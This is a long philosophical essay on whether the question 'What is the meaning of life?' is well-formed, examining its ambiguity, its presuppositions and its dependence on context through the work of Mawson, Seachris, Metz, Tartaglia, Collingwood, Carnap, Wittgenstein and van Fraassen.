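If the question has several readings, that would explain two reactions that Mawson believes nearly everyone has. When a sage says that the meaning of life is to gain wisdom, or to give and receive love, people think both "There must be more to it than that" and "There's something in that". The sage has to answer one reading, so even a correct answer leaves the others unanswered. Mawson suspects that religious believers react the same way when told that the meaning of life is union with God, although they can't imagine anything better.

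People do think that there is something in a proposed answer and that there must be more to it, but a partial answer to a single question can produce the same reactions. A student who asks what caused the First World War and hears "the assassination of Franz Ferdinand" will react this way, because the assassination is only one part of an answer that has many.

Mawson has a better argument. Even if philosophers listed every legitimate reading of the question with its correct answer, he says, people would still be dissatisfied, because some kinds of meaning exclude others. Jean-Paul Sartre valued the freedom to decide for oneself what to be, while Tolstoy wanted a meaning that death would not destroy. If there is a God who preserves what is best in people's lives for ever, Tolstoy gets what he wanted, but people are no longer entirely free to decide what they are for. If there is no God, they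 have Sartre's freedom, but everything they do eventually comes to nothing. Not even an omnipotent being could make a life fully meaningful in both ways. The causes of the war do not exclude one another like this. If one fact would give people more of what Sartre wanted and less of what Tolstoy wanted, the two men wanted different things.

But Mawson also moves some way back towards a single question. He compares a charity worker who does a little good and is soon forgotten with a notorious murderer whose crimes inspire films and new gun laws. The murderer's life has more meaning in the sense that it has larger consequences, yet most people would say that the charity worker's life has a *deeper* meaning. Mawson concludes that anyone who asks seriously wants above all to know the deepest kind of meaning, and would reorder the chart after finding out what it was. If so, there are many questions,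 but the answer to one of them determines how the rest should be ordered. He adds that nobody can say exactly what that question is until philosophers have settled a good deal about God and the nature of value.

### The father in the playroom

Nozick combined several senses of a meaningful life into one formula. As Moncavo (2023) explains in *Buscando conexões*, he noticed that people who call a life meaningful may have in mind that it follows a plan, that the person living it intends it to have a certain pattern, that others can see the pattern, or that they can learn something good from it. According to his formula, a life is meaningful if the pattern it openly exemplifies teaches a positive lesson. The formula applies to individual lives and leaves open what the pattern or the lesson should be.

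Seachris tried to find a single reading of the larger question. His 2009 account starts with a father who hears screaming from the playroom, finds his children fighting and demands, "What is the meaning of this?" According to Kıymaz (2019), in *On the meaning of “the meaning of life”*, Seachris takes the father to want an accurate story about the fight, not a definition. He has seen the end of the fight and needs the rest of the story to understand what he has seen and decide what to do.

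People who wonder about life are in a similar position, Seachris thinks, because they too have come in partway through. They know that they exist, that they care about things, that they suffer and that they will die. He lists five matters that they want to understand:

1. why anything exists, including human beings and themselves
2. whether life has a purpose, and where the purpose comes from
3. what makes the things they care about worthwhile, if anything does
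4. why there is pain and suffering
5. how it all ends, and whether death is final

On this account, the meaning of life is a true narrative that deals with all five and shows how they fit together. The Internet Encyclopedia says that any worldview, religious or scientific, is therefore a candidate. It quotes the nineteenth-century philosopher Wilhelm Dilthey, who, like Tolstoy, treated three questions as one: "Where did I come from? Why do I exist? What will become of me?" Dilthey called this the most general question of all.

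Seachris prefers his reading partly because it keeps the original wording, which has the grammar of a request for one thing. He also argues that purpose and value are different concepts from meaning, so philosophers who substitute them have changed the subject. In 2019 he added that "What is the purpose of life?" leaves out origins, suffering and death. He also added that, on his reading, the many people who ask about life's meaning are not confused.

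The last reason is weaker than it looks, because people can ask several things in one sentence without being confused. A woman who asks her son "How was school?" wants to know about his lessons, his friends and his lunch, and both of them understand this. The example of the father is more persuasive. It shows that "What is the meaning of this?" can be an ordinary request for an explanation, and "meaning" could have the same sense in "the meaning of life".

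Kıymaz agrees with Seachris that "the meaning" has a single sense, but thinks Seachris has picked the wrong one. On Kıymaz's account, the meaning of a thing is its *original function*, the function that explains why it exists. No one needs to have intended this function. Detecting light, for example, is the original function of eyes, even blind ones. If geneticists created a clone to study her, being studied would be the meaning of her life. The fact that a person's parents had sex also explains why that person exists, but nobody regards it as even a candidate for the meaning of that person's life. Kıymaz's account excludes such explanations because they are not functions, whereas Seachris's needs some other way to exclude them.

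Kıymaz also separates the *meaning* of a life from its *meaningfulness*. A meaning can be bad. If a god created certain people to end up in hell, that would be the meaning of their lives, but it would not make their lives any more meaningful. A life is meaningful only if it has a good original function and fulfils it.

The playroom case is harder for Kıymaz. If the children fought because of a misunderstanding, the fight was not *for* anything, and he accepts that it then had no meaning, assuming that the father uses the word in the same sense as people who ask about life. Yet a father who hears about the misunderstanding has learned what he wanted to know, and would be surprised to hear that his question had no direct answer. Kıymaz has probably described what many people want to know about human existence, but this is what Seachris calls purpose, widened to include functions that nobody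 intended.

He also concedes that "life" remains ambiguous and that a pluralist treatment probably suits it better. If he is right about everything, the grid shrinks from fifteen questions to five, and the person asking still has to say whose life, or what else, the question is about.

### Whether sense-making unites the other questions

Suppose scientists completed a true account of how the universe began, how humans evolved, why animals feel pain and how the sun will burn out. The parts of this account would fit together very well. The Internet Encyclopedia observes that many people would still say life makes no sense if there is no ultimate justice and death is final. Their complaint would be that the world, as the account describes it, does not fit with what they hope for, not that the explanation has a gap.

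"Making sense" can therefore mean two things. If it means only that people can understand how the facts are connected, the scientific account makes sense of life, and someone can accept all of it and still ask whether anything matters. Sense-making is then one column of the grid and does not include the other two. If "making sense" also requires the account to say what matters, or to satisfy people's hopes, it covers significance and purpose, but only because Seachris has made them requirements for an answer.

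He relies largely on his list of five matters to make the question a single one. He gives "meaning" one sense by taking "life" to stand for a whole collection of puzzles, so the questions that the amalgam view finds in the word "meaning" are now contained in the word "life". The question is a single request in the same way as "Tell me about the trial", although a good reply to that has to cover the charge, the evidence and the verdict.

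Seachris does add a requirement that a list of separate answers lacks, which is that the answers fit together. Someone might come to believe, on separate occasions, that a loving God made human beings and that most suffering serves no purpose. Each belief answers a question on the list, but the person would still want to know how both could be true, and might well put this by asking what the meaning of life is. Szymichowski (2026), in *Beyond proper fit. Integrity, narrative and the meaning of life*, argues that even fitting together is not enough, because Seachris leaves room for an account of what makes a narrative a "live option" for a particular person. A lifelong atheist can see that a Hindu account of rebirth is coherent and still be unable to use it to make sense of anything.

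Some philosophers have gone further than Seachris did in 2009 and held that all talk of life's meaning, including the meaning of one person's life, concerns how intelligible a life is within some wider frame. Metz, in the 2026 revision of his Stanford Encyclopedia entry, calls this "something of an 'interpretive turn'". He grants that the approach promises to unite many uses of the word "meaning", but records three objections. He had set out two of them at greater length in 2019, so the two texts are not independent verdicts.

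One objection is that meaning in life seems good for its own sake, whereas intelligibility does not. A petty tyrant's life may be easy to understand from beginning to end without being any better for it.

Another concerns the *ineffable*, which nobody can put into words or even concepts. Some philosophers hold that life's meaning ultimately depends on something ineffable. Metz (2019), in *Recent Work on the Meaning of “Life’s Meaning”*, gives one of their reasons: if each meaningful thing gets its meaning from another, the series can end only in something beyond human life that we cannot understand. Even if these philosophers are mistaken, they do not seem to contradict themselves, as they would if "meaning" simply meant what makes life intelligible. Seachris could reply that such a meaning might be intelligible to a god, though this would not satisfy people who think it is beyond all concepts.

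The third objection is that actions themselves can have meaning, whether or not anyone interprets them. Metz imagines a person who hears a child screaming in a burning house and risks their life to save the child. The rescue may be out of character and fit no story the rescuer would tell, and the rescuer may never think about it again. Their society may not value children of the child's ethnic group, but the rescue still seems meaningful. Metz also argues that if someone other than Shakespeare wrote the plays and nobody ever found out, writing them gave that person's life meaning even though no one understood their life that way.

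These objections are convincing about meaning *in* life, but they are weaker against Seachris's reading of the question about life as a whole. Someone who asks what the meaning of life is does not expect to hear about a rescue. If they learned that a demon had created human beings for sport, they would have an answer, though a dreadful one, so the answer need not be good for its own sake. Only the objection about ineffability applies fully to both topics.

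Defending Seachris in this way means accepting that "meaning" has at least two senses in this area, value when people discuss single lives and explanation when they discuss existence as a whole. Anyone who says "the meaning of life" without specifying which "life" they mean therefore leaves both words ambiguous. Metz's own position allows for this, since he accepts that people sometimes want a sense-making explanation and counts it as one part of the amalgam.

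The question is therefore a good one on the sense-making reading, and some people mean it that way. But Seachris has not shown that everyone who asks it does, and the widower who wants to know whether his life matters probably does not.

### Whether ambiguity makes the question ill-formed

A person can use an ambiguous sentence to ask a well-formed question, one that settles what would count as an answer. "Where is the bank?" is ambiguous, but it is clear what someone who needs cash means by it. "What is the meaning of life?" is ambiguous too, since "To love one another" answers it on one reading but not on another. A particular person who asks it can still have a clear question in mind.

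An asker who has one reading in mind can remove the ambiguity by saying which. A theology student who asks about the meaning of life in a seminar on creation probably wants to know God's purpose for humanity, and the others in the room will understand this without discussion. Someone who has several readings in mind has asked several questions, and each can be well-formed even if the sentence used to ask them is not. That person can reasonably ask the question but can't reasonably expect one short answer.

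Only some readings of the question are possible. Mawson argues that nobody who asks about the meaning of life could be asking, even in part, a question to which 42 might be the answer, because competent speakers collectively determine what the words can mean. Their opinions do not determine which answer is correct. Some cases will remain unclear, such as whether a person who asks about life's meaning is partly asking what makes life emotionally satisfying. Mawson calls this *persistent vagueness* and thinks it does little harm. People can argue usefully about poverty, for example, without agreeing on exactly who is poor.

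Overlooked ambiguity does more damage in arguments. One person might say that life has no meaning because nothing created the universe for a purpose, while another says that it has plenty because her work and her children matter. Both are right, but they may keep arguing because they don't notice that they are using "meaning" in different senses.

People who ask the question with no definite reading in mind are the hardest to help. Schmidtz (2001), in *The Meanings of Life*, imagines a sage trained in analytic philosophy who has little patience with them. The sage calls the seeker's ambiguity "a form of self-indulgence" and says, "Figure out your real question". In the sage's view, asking for the meaning of all life is like asking for the one meaning of all words, when only particular words and particular lives have meanings. The sage also points out that an abstract painting's meaning and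 its value are different topics, and that the seeker may be asking about either, or may really want advice about what to do next.

The sage assumes that the seeker already has a real question and only needs to find it. Mawson doubts that this is usually so. A seeker who was shown a list of possible readings would have no list of their own to check it against. They would be more likely to say of some reading that they had never thought about it, but that it was now part of what they wanted to ask. On Mawson's description, clarifying the question partly means deciding what to ask. Until the seeker has done some of this, no reply could count as the answer to their question, and the question is not yet well-formed. It is still worth asking, because the seeker finds out which readings they care about by trying to answer it.

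## What the question takes for granted

People who have settled on one reading of the question still assume something when they ask it. A theology student who asks what God made human beings for assumes that God made them for something. Even a person who asks only "What is the meaning of life?" seems to assume that life has a meaning, and critics sometimes treat this as a fault in the question. Logicians have studied such assumptions in questions since at least the 1950s, and their work suggests that the fault is less serious than it sounds.

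### What all the direct answers have in common

Groenendijk and Stokhof's *Questions* lists three principles about questions that C. L. Hamblin proposed in 1958. The first is that an answer is a statement. The second is that the possible answers exclude one another and together cover every possibility. The third, which is close to the idea of a well-formed question, is that knowing what a question means is knowing what would count as an answer to it.

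On this picture, a question divides up all the ways the world might be. "What is the capital of Peru?" separates those in which the capital is Lima from those in which it is Cusco, and so on. If a question takes something for granted, there are also some in which that thing is false, and Groenendijk and Stokhof say that the only appropriate reply is then to point this out. For the question about life, the meaning is to love one another in some, to serve God in others, and in others there is no meaning. A nihilist thinks that the actual world is one of those without a meaning.

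According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Questions*, Nuel Belnap and Thomas Steel defined a question's presuppositions in 1976 as whatever must be true if any direct answer is to be true. Applied to life, the definition works like this:

1. Every direct answer has the form "*m* is the meaning of life", where *m* might be loving one another, serving God or anything else.
2. If *m* is the meaning of life, then life has a meaning.
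3. So if life has no meaning, no direct answer is true.
4. The question therefore presupposes that life has a meaning.

The same argument applies to other questions. "Who was the President of the USA in 1978?", for example, presupposes that the country had exactly one president that year. "There is none" is therefore a corrective answer to the question about life, as it is to the question about the king of France.

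If the question is reworded as "Does life have a meaning?", the same reply, "No, it has none", becomes a direct answer. Anyone who worries that "What is the meaning of life?" takes too much for granted can therefore ask this yes-or-no question first. It has presuppositions too, but they are harmless. It presupposes that there is life, just as "Was there a quorum at the meeting?" presupposes that the meeting took place.

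A question can have a true presupposition and still be a bad question. "Why is there something rather than nothing?" presupposes that there is something, which nobody doubts. Yet Heylen, in *Why Is There Something Rather Than Nothing?*, reports that some philosophers consider it ill-posed. Adolf Grünbaum objects that people who ask it treat nothingness as the natural state of affairs, so that existence needs a special explanation. Stephen Maitzen objects that "thing" is too indefinite a word. Heylen adds that in standard logic it is a theorem that something exists, so an explanation that deduces this from other facts is trivial, because the conclusion follows without them. In logics that allow for an empty world, the premises must already assert or imply that something exists, so the explanation begs the question.

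Grünbaum objects to a background assumption rather than a presupposition in Belnap and Steel's sense. People who ask about the meaning of life may similarly assume that the existence of human beings requires a reason, while that of Venus does not. Someone who rejects this assumption can still understand the question.

### One meaning or several

The word "the" adds another presupposition, that life has only one meaning. Bertrand Russell argued in 1905 that "The present King of France is bald" makes three claims: that at least one person is now king of France, that at most one person is, and that whoever is king of France is bald. Since France has no king, the sentence is false. "Love is the meaning of life" would claim, on the same pattern, that love is a meaning of life and that nothing else is. If *Mx* stands for "*x* is a meaning of life" and *l* for love, the claim is

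*Ml* ∧ ∀*y* (*My* → *y* = *l*)

The formula is false if life has no meaning, and also if life has two.

P. F. Strawson replied in 1950 that someone who says today that the king of France is bald has said nothing true or false, because France has no king. The sentence still makes sense, and people could have used it to say something true or false in the reign of Louis XIV. On this view, "Love is the meaning of life" would be neither true nor false if life had no meaning.

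Whether Russell or Strawson is right matters little for the question about life. Both theories imply that no direct answer is true unless life has exactly one meaning, which is all Belnap and Steel's definition requires. Both also allow a nihilist to say truly that life has no meaning, since the nihilist is not trying to pick one out. If life has no meaning and someone says that its meaning is love, Russell and Strawson would disagree only about how to describe the mistake, and neither would call the claim nonsense.

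Many people would rather answer with a list than a single item. They can still speak of "the" meaning of life, because one meaning may have many sources. A waiter who names five dishes has answered the question "What is the menu?", and love, knowledge and the making of beautiful things might likewise together make up the meaning of life. But the items have to belong together, perhaps as parts of one plan or as contributions to one kind of flourishing. If they were unrelated, life would have several meanings and "the" would be a mistake. Sartre's freedom and Tolstoy's permanence would be even harder to combine, if Mawson is right that a life cannot have both in full.

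But it would not be a serious mistake. Groenendijk and Stokhof discuss questions that seem to have several equally good answers, such as "Where can I buy an Italian newspaper?", and note that Belnap called the idea that every question has just one complete true answer the "Unique Answer Fallacy". A traveller who asks for the way to the station assumes that there is one route, but will not mind hearing that there are two. Someone who asked for the meaning of life would probably be delighted to learn that it had three, and would be left with nothing they had asked for only if it had none.

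### Whether people who are unsure may ask

If the question presupposes that life has a meaning, perhaps only people who know that it has one should ask. Falbo's *Inquiry for the Mistaken and Confused* examines a more general rule, defended by the philosopher Willard-Kyle, that people should inquire into a question only if they know that it has a true, complete and direct answer. The rule would explain why it sounds wrong to say "I don't know that Russell quit smoking, but why did he quit?" It would also mean that Tolstoy should not have asked his question, because he did not know whether life had a meaning.

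Falbo considers the rule too strict. She imagines a tired tourist who asks a stranger where the local coffee shop is and learns that the town banned coffee years ago. The tourist does not get an answer, but she loses a false belief and can change her plans. Falbo proposes a weaker rule, that people should not inquire into a question if they can rationally be sure that inquiring will not improve their knowledge or understanding of it. Under this rule, someone who is unsure whether life has a meaning may ask what it is, since they would learn something important from a good argument that life has none.

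Willard-Kyle also exempts conditional questions from his rule, so a doubter can ask "What is the meaning of life, if it has one?" without claiming to know that it does. Many people who leave out the last clause probably intend it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on questions notes that someone who denies the "if" clause of a conditional question dispels the issue without resolving it as the asker intended. When people hear that life has no meaning, they often accept this as a reply but still feel that nobody has told them what they wanted to know.

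### Assumptions too deep to check

People can doubt that life has a meaning and investigate whether it does. The Oxford philosopher R. G. Collingwood thought that some other assumptions cannot be investigated. In *An Essay on Metaphysics* (1940), he argued that every statement answers a question and every question rests on presuppositions. He wrote that some of the unspoken thoughts behind a statement "are not merely its context, they are its presuppositions" (quoted on nLab, an online reference work).

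Collingwood called most presuppositions *relative*, meaning that people take them for granted in asking one question but could reach them as answers to another. A detective who asks when the butler left the house presupposes that he left, but can also ask whether he did. An *absolute* presupposition is never the answer to a question. Collingwood's example is a pathologist looking for the cause of a symptom. If someone keeps asking how he knows that everything has a cause, he is likely to lose his temper, because he never found this out and could not have begun his research without assuming it. Collingwood concluded that absolute presuppositions are neither true nor false, and that a philosopher's job is to discover which ones people have held at different times.

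By this test, "Life has a meaning" is a relative presupposition for most people who ask about it today, because they can also ask whether it is true. It is closer to absolute for a woman who believes that everything happens for a reason. After each misfortune she asks what the reason was, but never whether there was one, and no misfortune could persuade her that there wasn't. Collingwood thought that Christians similarly presuppose that God exists instead of concluding it from evidence.

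Rudolf Carnap drew a related distinction in 1950. He used *framework* to mean a system of expressions together with rules for using them. People ask *internal* questions within a framework, and its rules show how to answer them. "Is there a prime number greater than a hundred?" is internal to arithmetic, and anyone who finds 101 can answer it. *External* questions are about the framework itself. Carnap thought that "Do numbers really exist?", asked by someone who already knows arithmetic, has no true or false answer. In his view, it makes sense only as a practical question about whether to talk in terms of numbers, which people should decide by how useful such talk is.

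Suppose a Presbyterian and an unbeliever both ask what the meaning of life is. The Presbyterian grew up with the Westminster Shorter Catechism of 1647, which begins by asking for the chief end of man and answers that it is "to glorify God, and to enjoy him forever". Her question is internal, in Carnap's sense, because she asks it within a framework that gives her a way to look for an answer, by reading scripture and consulting her church. She may only want to know what the answer requires of her. The unbeliever has no such method, and he may be asking whether to adopt the framework at all, that is, whether to think about human life in terms of a creator's purposes. The catechism can't help him decide, because it answers from within that framework.

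Carnap's account explains why the unbeliever and the Presbyterian would want different kinds of help, but it misdescribes their disagreement. They disagree about whether there is a creator, and neither believes that they merely prefer different vocabularies. Collingwood's account has the same weakness. Thomas Aquinas gave five arguments for God's existence, so he treated it as the answer to a question, as many believers and unbelievers have since.

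People with different frameworks can still understand each other. In another passage that nLab quotes, Collingwood says that people can understand a philosopher's doctrines by grasping the questions behind them, even if they would never have asked those questions themselves. The unbeliever knows what the catechism says human beings are for. He and the Presbyterian recognise the same direct answer, but disagree about whether it is true and how anyone could find out.

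### Tartaglia's film

In *Philosophy in a Meaningless Life*, Tartaglia (2016) thinks that the question presupposes much more than that life has a meaning. It leads immediately to another question, "Why do human beings exist?" Computers have a meaning because people made them to carry out tasks. Those who ask about the meaning of life assume that human beings also exist for a reason, and want to know what value this reason gives to human life. The reason might be part of a cosmic plan too strange for anyone to understand, which would make the answer obscure but leave the question clear.

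Tartaglia explains what kind of thing could provide such a reason in *The Real Question of the Meaning of Life*. People discussing the meaning *in* an early Western talk about the characters and their motives, while people discussing the meaning *of* the film talk about the society that produced it, and how the film reveals that society's prejudices against Native Americans and flattering picture of its own past. The meaning of life would similarly require a wider context, related to human life as the society is to the film. Tartaglia does not think the physical universe can be this context, since it has no meaning to pass on, so the context would have to be something beyond the universe, usually taken to be God.

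Tartaglia does not believe that any such context exists. He holds that "there isn't one" is an appropriate response to the question, and he gives that response himself, calling it nihilism. Unlike Ayer in 1947, he considers the question clear and answers it by denying its presupposition.

Tartaglia also denies that nihilism is bad news. If reality existed for a reason, human life might be good or bad depending on whether it served that reason or got in its way. If there is no reason, there is no standard by which the lack of one could be bad. He answers the objection that a life without meaning is still worse than the meaningful life we can imagine by saying that we can just as easily imagine a life with a bad meaning, and nihilism looks good by comparison. This would not satisfy a woman who stops believing in a loving God after forty years, since she is comparing the world with the one she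 had counted on, not with any world she can imagine. He accepts that discovering the truth may cause pain, but says that the fact itself is no worse for that, just as a man's distress at realising he is short does not make his height bad.

### "Compared to what?"

Veal (2017), in *'Life is Meaningless.' Compared to What?*, begins his criticism with the film. He suggests typing "the meaning of the film" and a well-known title into a search engine. In his experience, people who use the phrase want an interpretation and are not usually asking about the society that made the film. Someone baffled by the last scenes of *2001: A Space Odyssey* wants help making sense of them, which a lecture on America in the 1960s would not provide. If people normally use "the meaning of" this way, the phrase does not imply a wider context.

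Belnap and Steel's definition supports Veal on this point. "The meaning of life is to love one another" is a direct answer, and a person can believe it without contradiction while denying that anything exists beyond the universe. To derive a wider context from this answer, Tartaglia must also assume that only a wider context can give a thing meaning and that nothing inside the universe could be a wide enough one. People who ask the question can reject either assumption, so the question itself takes neither for granted.

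Veal also denies that Tartaglia has identified a single question. Tartaglia says that senses of "meaning" such as value, significance and purpose are easily related to the one obvious philosophical question in the area. But "What is the value of the human species?" and "What is the purpose of the human species?" do not seem to be the same question. Veal argues that they would coincide only for a creator who made human beings for a purpose and valued them for serving it. Tartaglia's question therefore amounts to "Why did God create us?", and Veal finds it strange that an atheist would regard this as the central question of philosophy.

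Tartaglia says that an activity can strike us as absurd only in comparison with other activities, so they could not all be absurd at once. Veal asks why the same is not true of meaninglessness. People call a job meaningless because they know of jobs that are not. If there is nothing outside human life to compare it with, it makes no sense to call all of human life meaningless.

The objection succeeds if "meaningless" means "worthless", but not if it means "existing for no reason". Some words that describe an absence involve no comparison. If every house in a village is empty, each of them is still empty. In the same way, it could be true that all human beings exist for no reason. But Tartaglia also calls a meaningless life "valueless or worthless", and people do judge worth by comparison, or by what somebody needs. He says he means only that value is not essential to what life is. Veal finds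 this hard to reconcile with the film, where meaning depends on a thing's relation to something else. Computers have a purpose because people gave them one, and nobody thinks that this makes them valuable in themselves. Tartaglia would do better to defend only the claim that we exist for no reason.

Veal does not think much of that claim either, because he thinks it confused to suppose that a species could have a purpose. He asks what penguins are for, and says it does not strike him as profound that Venus has no overall meaning. But he also says we have "long since known" that species do not have purposes, and credits the last two centuries of science. If people had to discover this, it is not true merely because of what "species" and "purpose" mean. People who once asked what penguins were for were asking an intelligible question with a false presupposition, and the same may be true of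 people who ask what they themselves are for.

Veal has a better case when he complains that Tartaglia hardly argues for nihilism. Tartaglia writes that, like many others, he sees no good reason to think life has a meaning, but he does not examine the reasons theists have offered. "There is none" is a claim about the world, so someone who gives it as an answer needs to support it as much as someone who says the meaning of life is love.

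### Whether the question presupposes God

In *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*, a computer gives the answer 42, and its builders then order a larger one to work out what the question was. The larger computer is the Earth, and human beings are part of its workings. Human beings in the novel therefore exist for a purpose, and readers can understand this without thinking of the builders as gods. One could also ask what the builders are for, but that is a different question. So even on the purpose reading, "What is the meaning of life?" presupposes that human beings are for something, and being made by God is only one way this could be true.

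Other readings presuppose other things, and only the explicitly theological one requires God.

| The question on one reading | What it presupposes | Corrective answer |
|---|---|---|
| What did God make human beings for? | God made human beings for something | "There is no God", or "God had no purpose in mind" |
| What are human beings for? | Human beings are for something | "They are not for anything" |
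| How do the main facts of human life fit together? | They do fit together | "They don't" |
| What makes it matter that there are human beings? | It does matter | "It doesn't matter" |

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites Tim Mulgan, Brooke Alan Trisel and Thaddeus Metz as philosophers who have tried to show that humanity could be significant without the God of traditional theism. Mulgan, in *Purpose in the Universe* (2015), defends the view that the universe has a purpose to which human beings are irrelevant. Tartaglia also allows that the reason for existence might have nothing to do with us. In that case the universe would have a purpose, but "What are human beings for?" might still have no true direct answer. Human beings could perhaps still matter if they came to recognise the purpose and serve it.

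Trisel's 2016 article considers whether humanity could be meaningful without God even though it will one day die out. In a book-length debate published in 2024, Seachris argues that God's purpose is needed as a source of objective values, while Metz defends a non-theistic account. If the question itself presupposed God, Metz could only reply that there is no such meaning, and they would have much less to debate.

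The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also points out that a person can believe that life needs God to be meaningful without believing that God exists, and gives Albert Camus as an example. Camus's conclusion that life is meaningless depends on both his atheism and the premise that meaning requires God. An atheist who rejects that premise can still give the question a direct answer.

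## Whether the question is incomplete without a context

People who ask a question can leave unsaid both what they presuppose and details that a listener needs to understand the question. Someone who asks "How far is it?", for example, may not say from where or to where. Several philosophers think that people who ask about the meaning of life also leave out details that a listener needs, but disagree about what is missing and whether anyone could supply it.

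### Five o'clock on the sun

Words can stop making sense when people take them out of the setting that gave them a use. In remark 350 of *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), Wittgenstein imagines someone explaining the sentence "It's 5 o'clock on the sun" by saying that everybody knows what five o'clock means here, and that it is simply the same time on the sun. This explains nothing, because nobody has settled when to call it "the same time" in both places. On Earth, the time of day depends roughly on where the sun stands in the sky, and people use it to catch trains and decide when to have lunch. None of this applies on the sun, where there is no sun overhead and nobody uses the time.

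Wittgenstein argued that we do not explain what it is for someone else to be in pain just by saying that they have the same thing we have had. People reason similarly about life when they suppose that human existence might have a point in the same sense that a job does. A job has a point if it helps a customer or feeds the worker's family. Until someone says what would take the place of the customer and the family, "in the same sense" explains no more than saying that five o'clock on the sun is "the same time" as five o'clock here.

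A vivid picture can hide the missing context. Wittgenstein says that when he hears that it is five o'clock on the sun, he can imagine a grandfather clock that shows five. People can likewise picture the meaning of life as a sentence in a sealed envelope without knowing what would make it the right answer.

He thought that "above" and "beneath" were an even better example. A woman in Lisbon can see that she is on top and that the Earth is beneath her. She has to think about it to realise that if she calls New Zealanders "beneath" her, they have just as much right to say it of her.

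"Above" still has a clear use relative to a place on the Earth's surface, so anyone can point upwards even though nobody can say who is really on top. People overlook the place because everyone they talk to is standing nearby. Even "five o'clock on the sun" could acquire a use. Astronauts on the International Space Station see about sixteen sunrises a day, and they keep Greenwich time because the space agencies agreed to. Wittgenstein is still right that someone has to make such an agreement, since nobody could work out the phrase's use from its words alone.

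Wittgenstein's examples therefore give more reason to ask for clarification than to call the question nonsense. In remark 353 he writes that asking how one could verify a statement is just a particular way of asking "How do you mean?" He only wants the speaker to explain a statement that the positivists would have rejected as unverifiable.

### Incomplete sentences and ill-formed questions

Many ordinary sentences depend on context, and this does not make them defective. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Meaning and Context-Sensitivity* gives "It is raining" as an example. If Mary says this in Rome, she means that it is raining in Rome, although she does not mention the city. Nobody can tell whether "Anna is ready" is true without knowing what she is supposed to be ready for, such as an exam or a climb. "Mark is short", said of a man 185 centimetres tall, is true in a conversation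 about basketball players but false in one about Americans in general.

A sentence is different from the question that somebody uses it to ask. A sentence is *incomplete* if its words alone do not determine what would count as an answer but a suitable context could. A question is *ill-formed* if nothing determines this even in the context where somebody asks it. "Is Anna ready?" is an incomplete sentence wherever it occurs, but her climbing partner can use it at the foot of the Eiger to ask a well-formed question. A stranger who found the sentence on a slip of paper and read it aloud, wanting an answer, would be asking an ill-formed question, but could repair it by finding out who Anna is and what she was planning. No context helps with "What is north of the North Pole?" as long as the words keep their usual meanings.

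Someone can ask "What is the meaning of life?" without stating a context and make no mistake, just as someone can ask "Is it raining?" without naming a place. Needing a context therefore doesn't make the question ill-formed. To show that it is ill-formed, critics would have to show that the context is usually missing or that no context could complete the question.

Speakers often don't have to state the context because there is an obvious default. People who ask the time want the local time, and a man in London who says on the phone that it is raining means in London. In a community where everyone has learned the same catechism, listeners will take "What is the meaning of life?" to be about God's purpose for human beings. The default is less obvious among strangers at a party. The *Oxford English Dictionary*'s definition, which mentions the purpose of existence, suggests that there is one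 even there, but a dictionary cannot show how many of the guests would understand the question that way.

The encyclopedia also describes sentences that are complete as they stand but are rarely used with their literal meaning. "All the students got an A" literally means that every student in existence did, but listeners take it to be about one class. "What is the meaning of life?" could work the same way. Someone who found it on a slip of paper could read it as a request for everything that would help to explain human existence. That request would be enormous but clear, and in conversation people would narrow it to the part that interests them.

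This works less well when people want to know whether life matters. Almost anything, even a scraped knee, matters by some standards and not by others. Asking whether life matters by every standard would be pointless, because the answer would be no for life and for everything else. Someone who asks whether life matters needs to have a standard in mind, just as someone who asks whether Anna is ready needs to have in mind what she would be ready for.

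Philosophers of language disagree about how context supplies a detail that a sentence leaves out. Some think that "It is raining" contains a hidden slot for a place, which the rules of the language require people to fill. Others think that listeners simply add the place because it makes sense of what they hear. The dispute makes little difference to the question about life, because on either theory the detail comes from the context and speakers do nothing wrong by leaving it out.

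### What a why-question leaves out

Many people who wonder about the meaning of life would also ask "Why are we here?" In *The Pragmatics of Explanation*, a chapter of his 1980 book *The Scientific Image*, the philosopher of science Bas van Fraassen worked out what a context has to supply before a why-question like this has an answer.

Context supplies, among other things, a set of alternatives. "Why did Adam eat the apple?" can mean "Why did Adam eat the apple rather than some other fruit?" or "Why did he eat it rather than give it back to Eve?" "Because he was hungry" is a good answer if the alternative was giving the apple back, but not if the alternative was eating another fruit.

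The setting also shows what kind of reason the asker wants. A father who asks why the porch light is on usually wants an answer like "We're expecting company". If his son tells him that the switch is closed and electricity is reaching the bulb, the son is being cheeky. But if they are rewiring the house and the father is afraid of a short circuit, he needs exactly that answer.

Van Fraassen concludes that a why-question has three parts:

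- the *topic*, *P*, which is the statement that the asker wants explained
- the *contrast class*, *X*, which is a set of alternatives that includes *P*
- the *relevance relation*, *R*, which determines what kind of reason would count

A direct answer says that *P* is true, in contrast to the other members of *X*, because *A*, where *A* is a reason of the kind that *R* picks out. Two people can ask "Why are we here?" in the same words and about the same topic but mean a different *X* or *R*.

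| | A student of evolution | A religious believer |
|---|---|---|
| Topic | There are human beings | There are human beings |
| Contrast class | There are human beings; the large dinosaurs survived and human beings never evolved | There are human beings; there are other animals but no human beings |
| Relevance relation | Events that led to the existence of human beings | A creator's intentions |
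| A direct answer | "Because an asteroid wiped out the large dinosaurs" | "Because God wanted creatures who could love him" |

Both answers could be true at once. Each would disappoint the other asker, although both questions are clear to people who know the askers. Even the meanings of "we" and "here" depend on the setting, since passengers who have landed at the wrong airport could ask the same question and want an explanation such as fog.

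Whether a question has an answer can depend on the choice of alternatives. Van Fraassen imagines a mother asking why her eldest son has paresis, a disease that only people with untreated syphilis develop. If she is comparing him with his healthy brothers, the answer is that he had untreated syphilis. But if every other member of his country club had it too, there may be no answer to why he has paresis and they do not. Similarly, biologists can explain why there are human beings rather than only other apes, but not why there are human beings rather than nothing at all, because theories of evolution start with living things.

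Filling in the missing parts can also add presuppositions. On van Fraassen's analysis, a why-question presupposes that its topic is true, that the alternatives are false, and that at least one reason of the relevant kind exists. The believer's question therefore presupposes that a creator had some intention that accounts for human beings. Neither the bare sentence "Why are we here?" nor the question asked by the student of evolution presupposes this. Completing the question may therefore make it clearer but also more likely to depend on a false assumption.

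Van Fraassen adds that people can properly reject a question in one setting and take it seriously in another, depending on which theories they accept. Modern physicists do not try to explain why a body keeps its velocity when no force acts on it. Someone who accepts evolutionary biology may likewise reject "What are human beings for?", much as Veal rejects the question about penguins.

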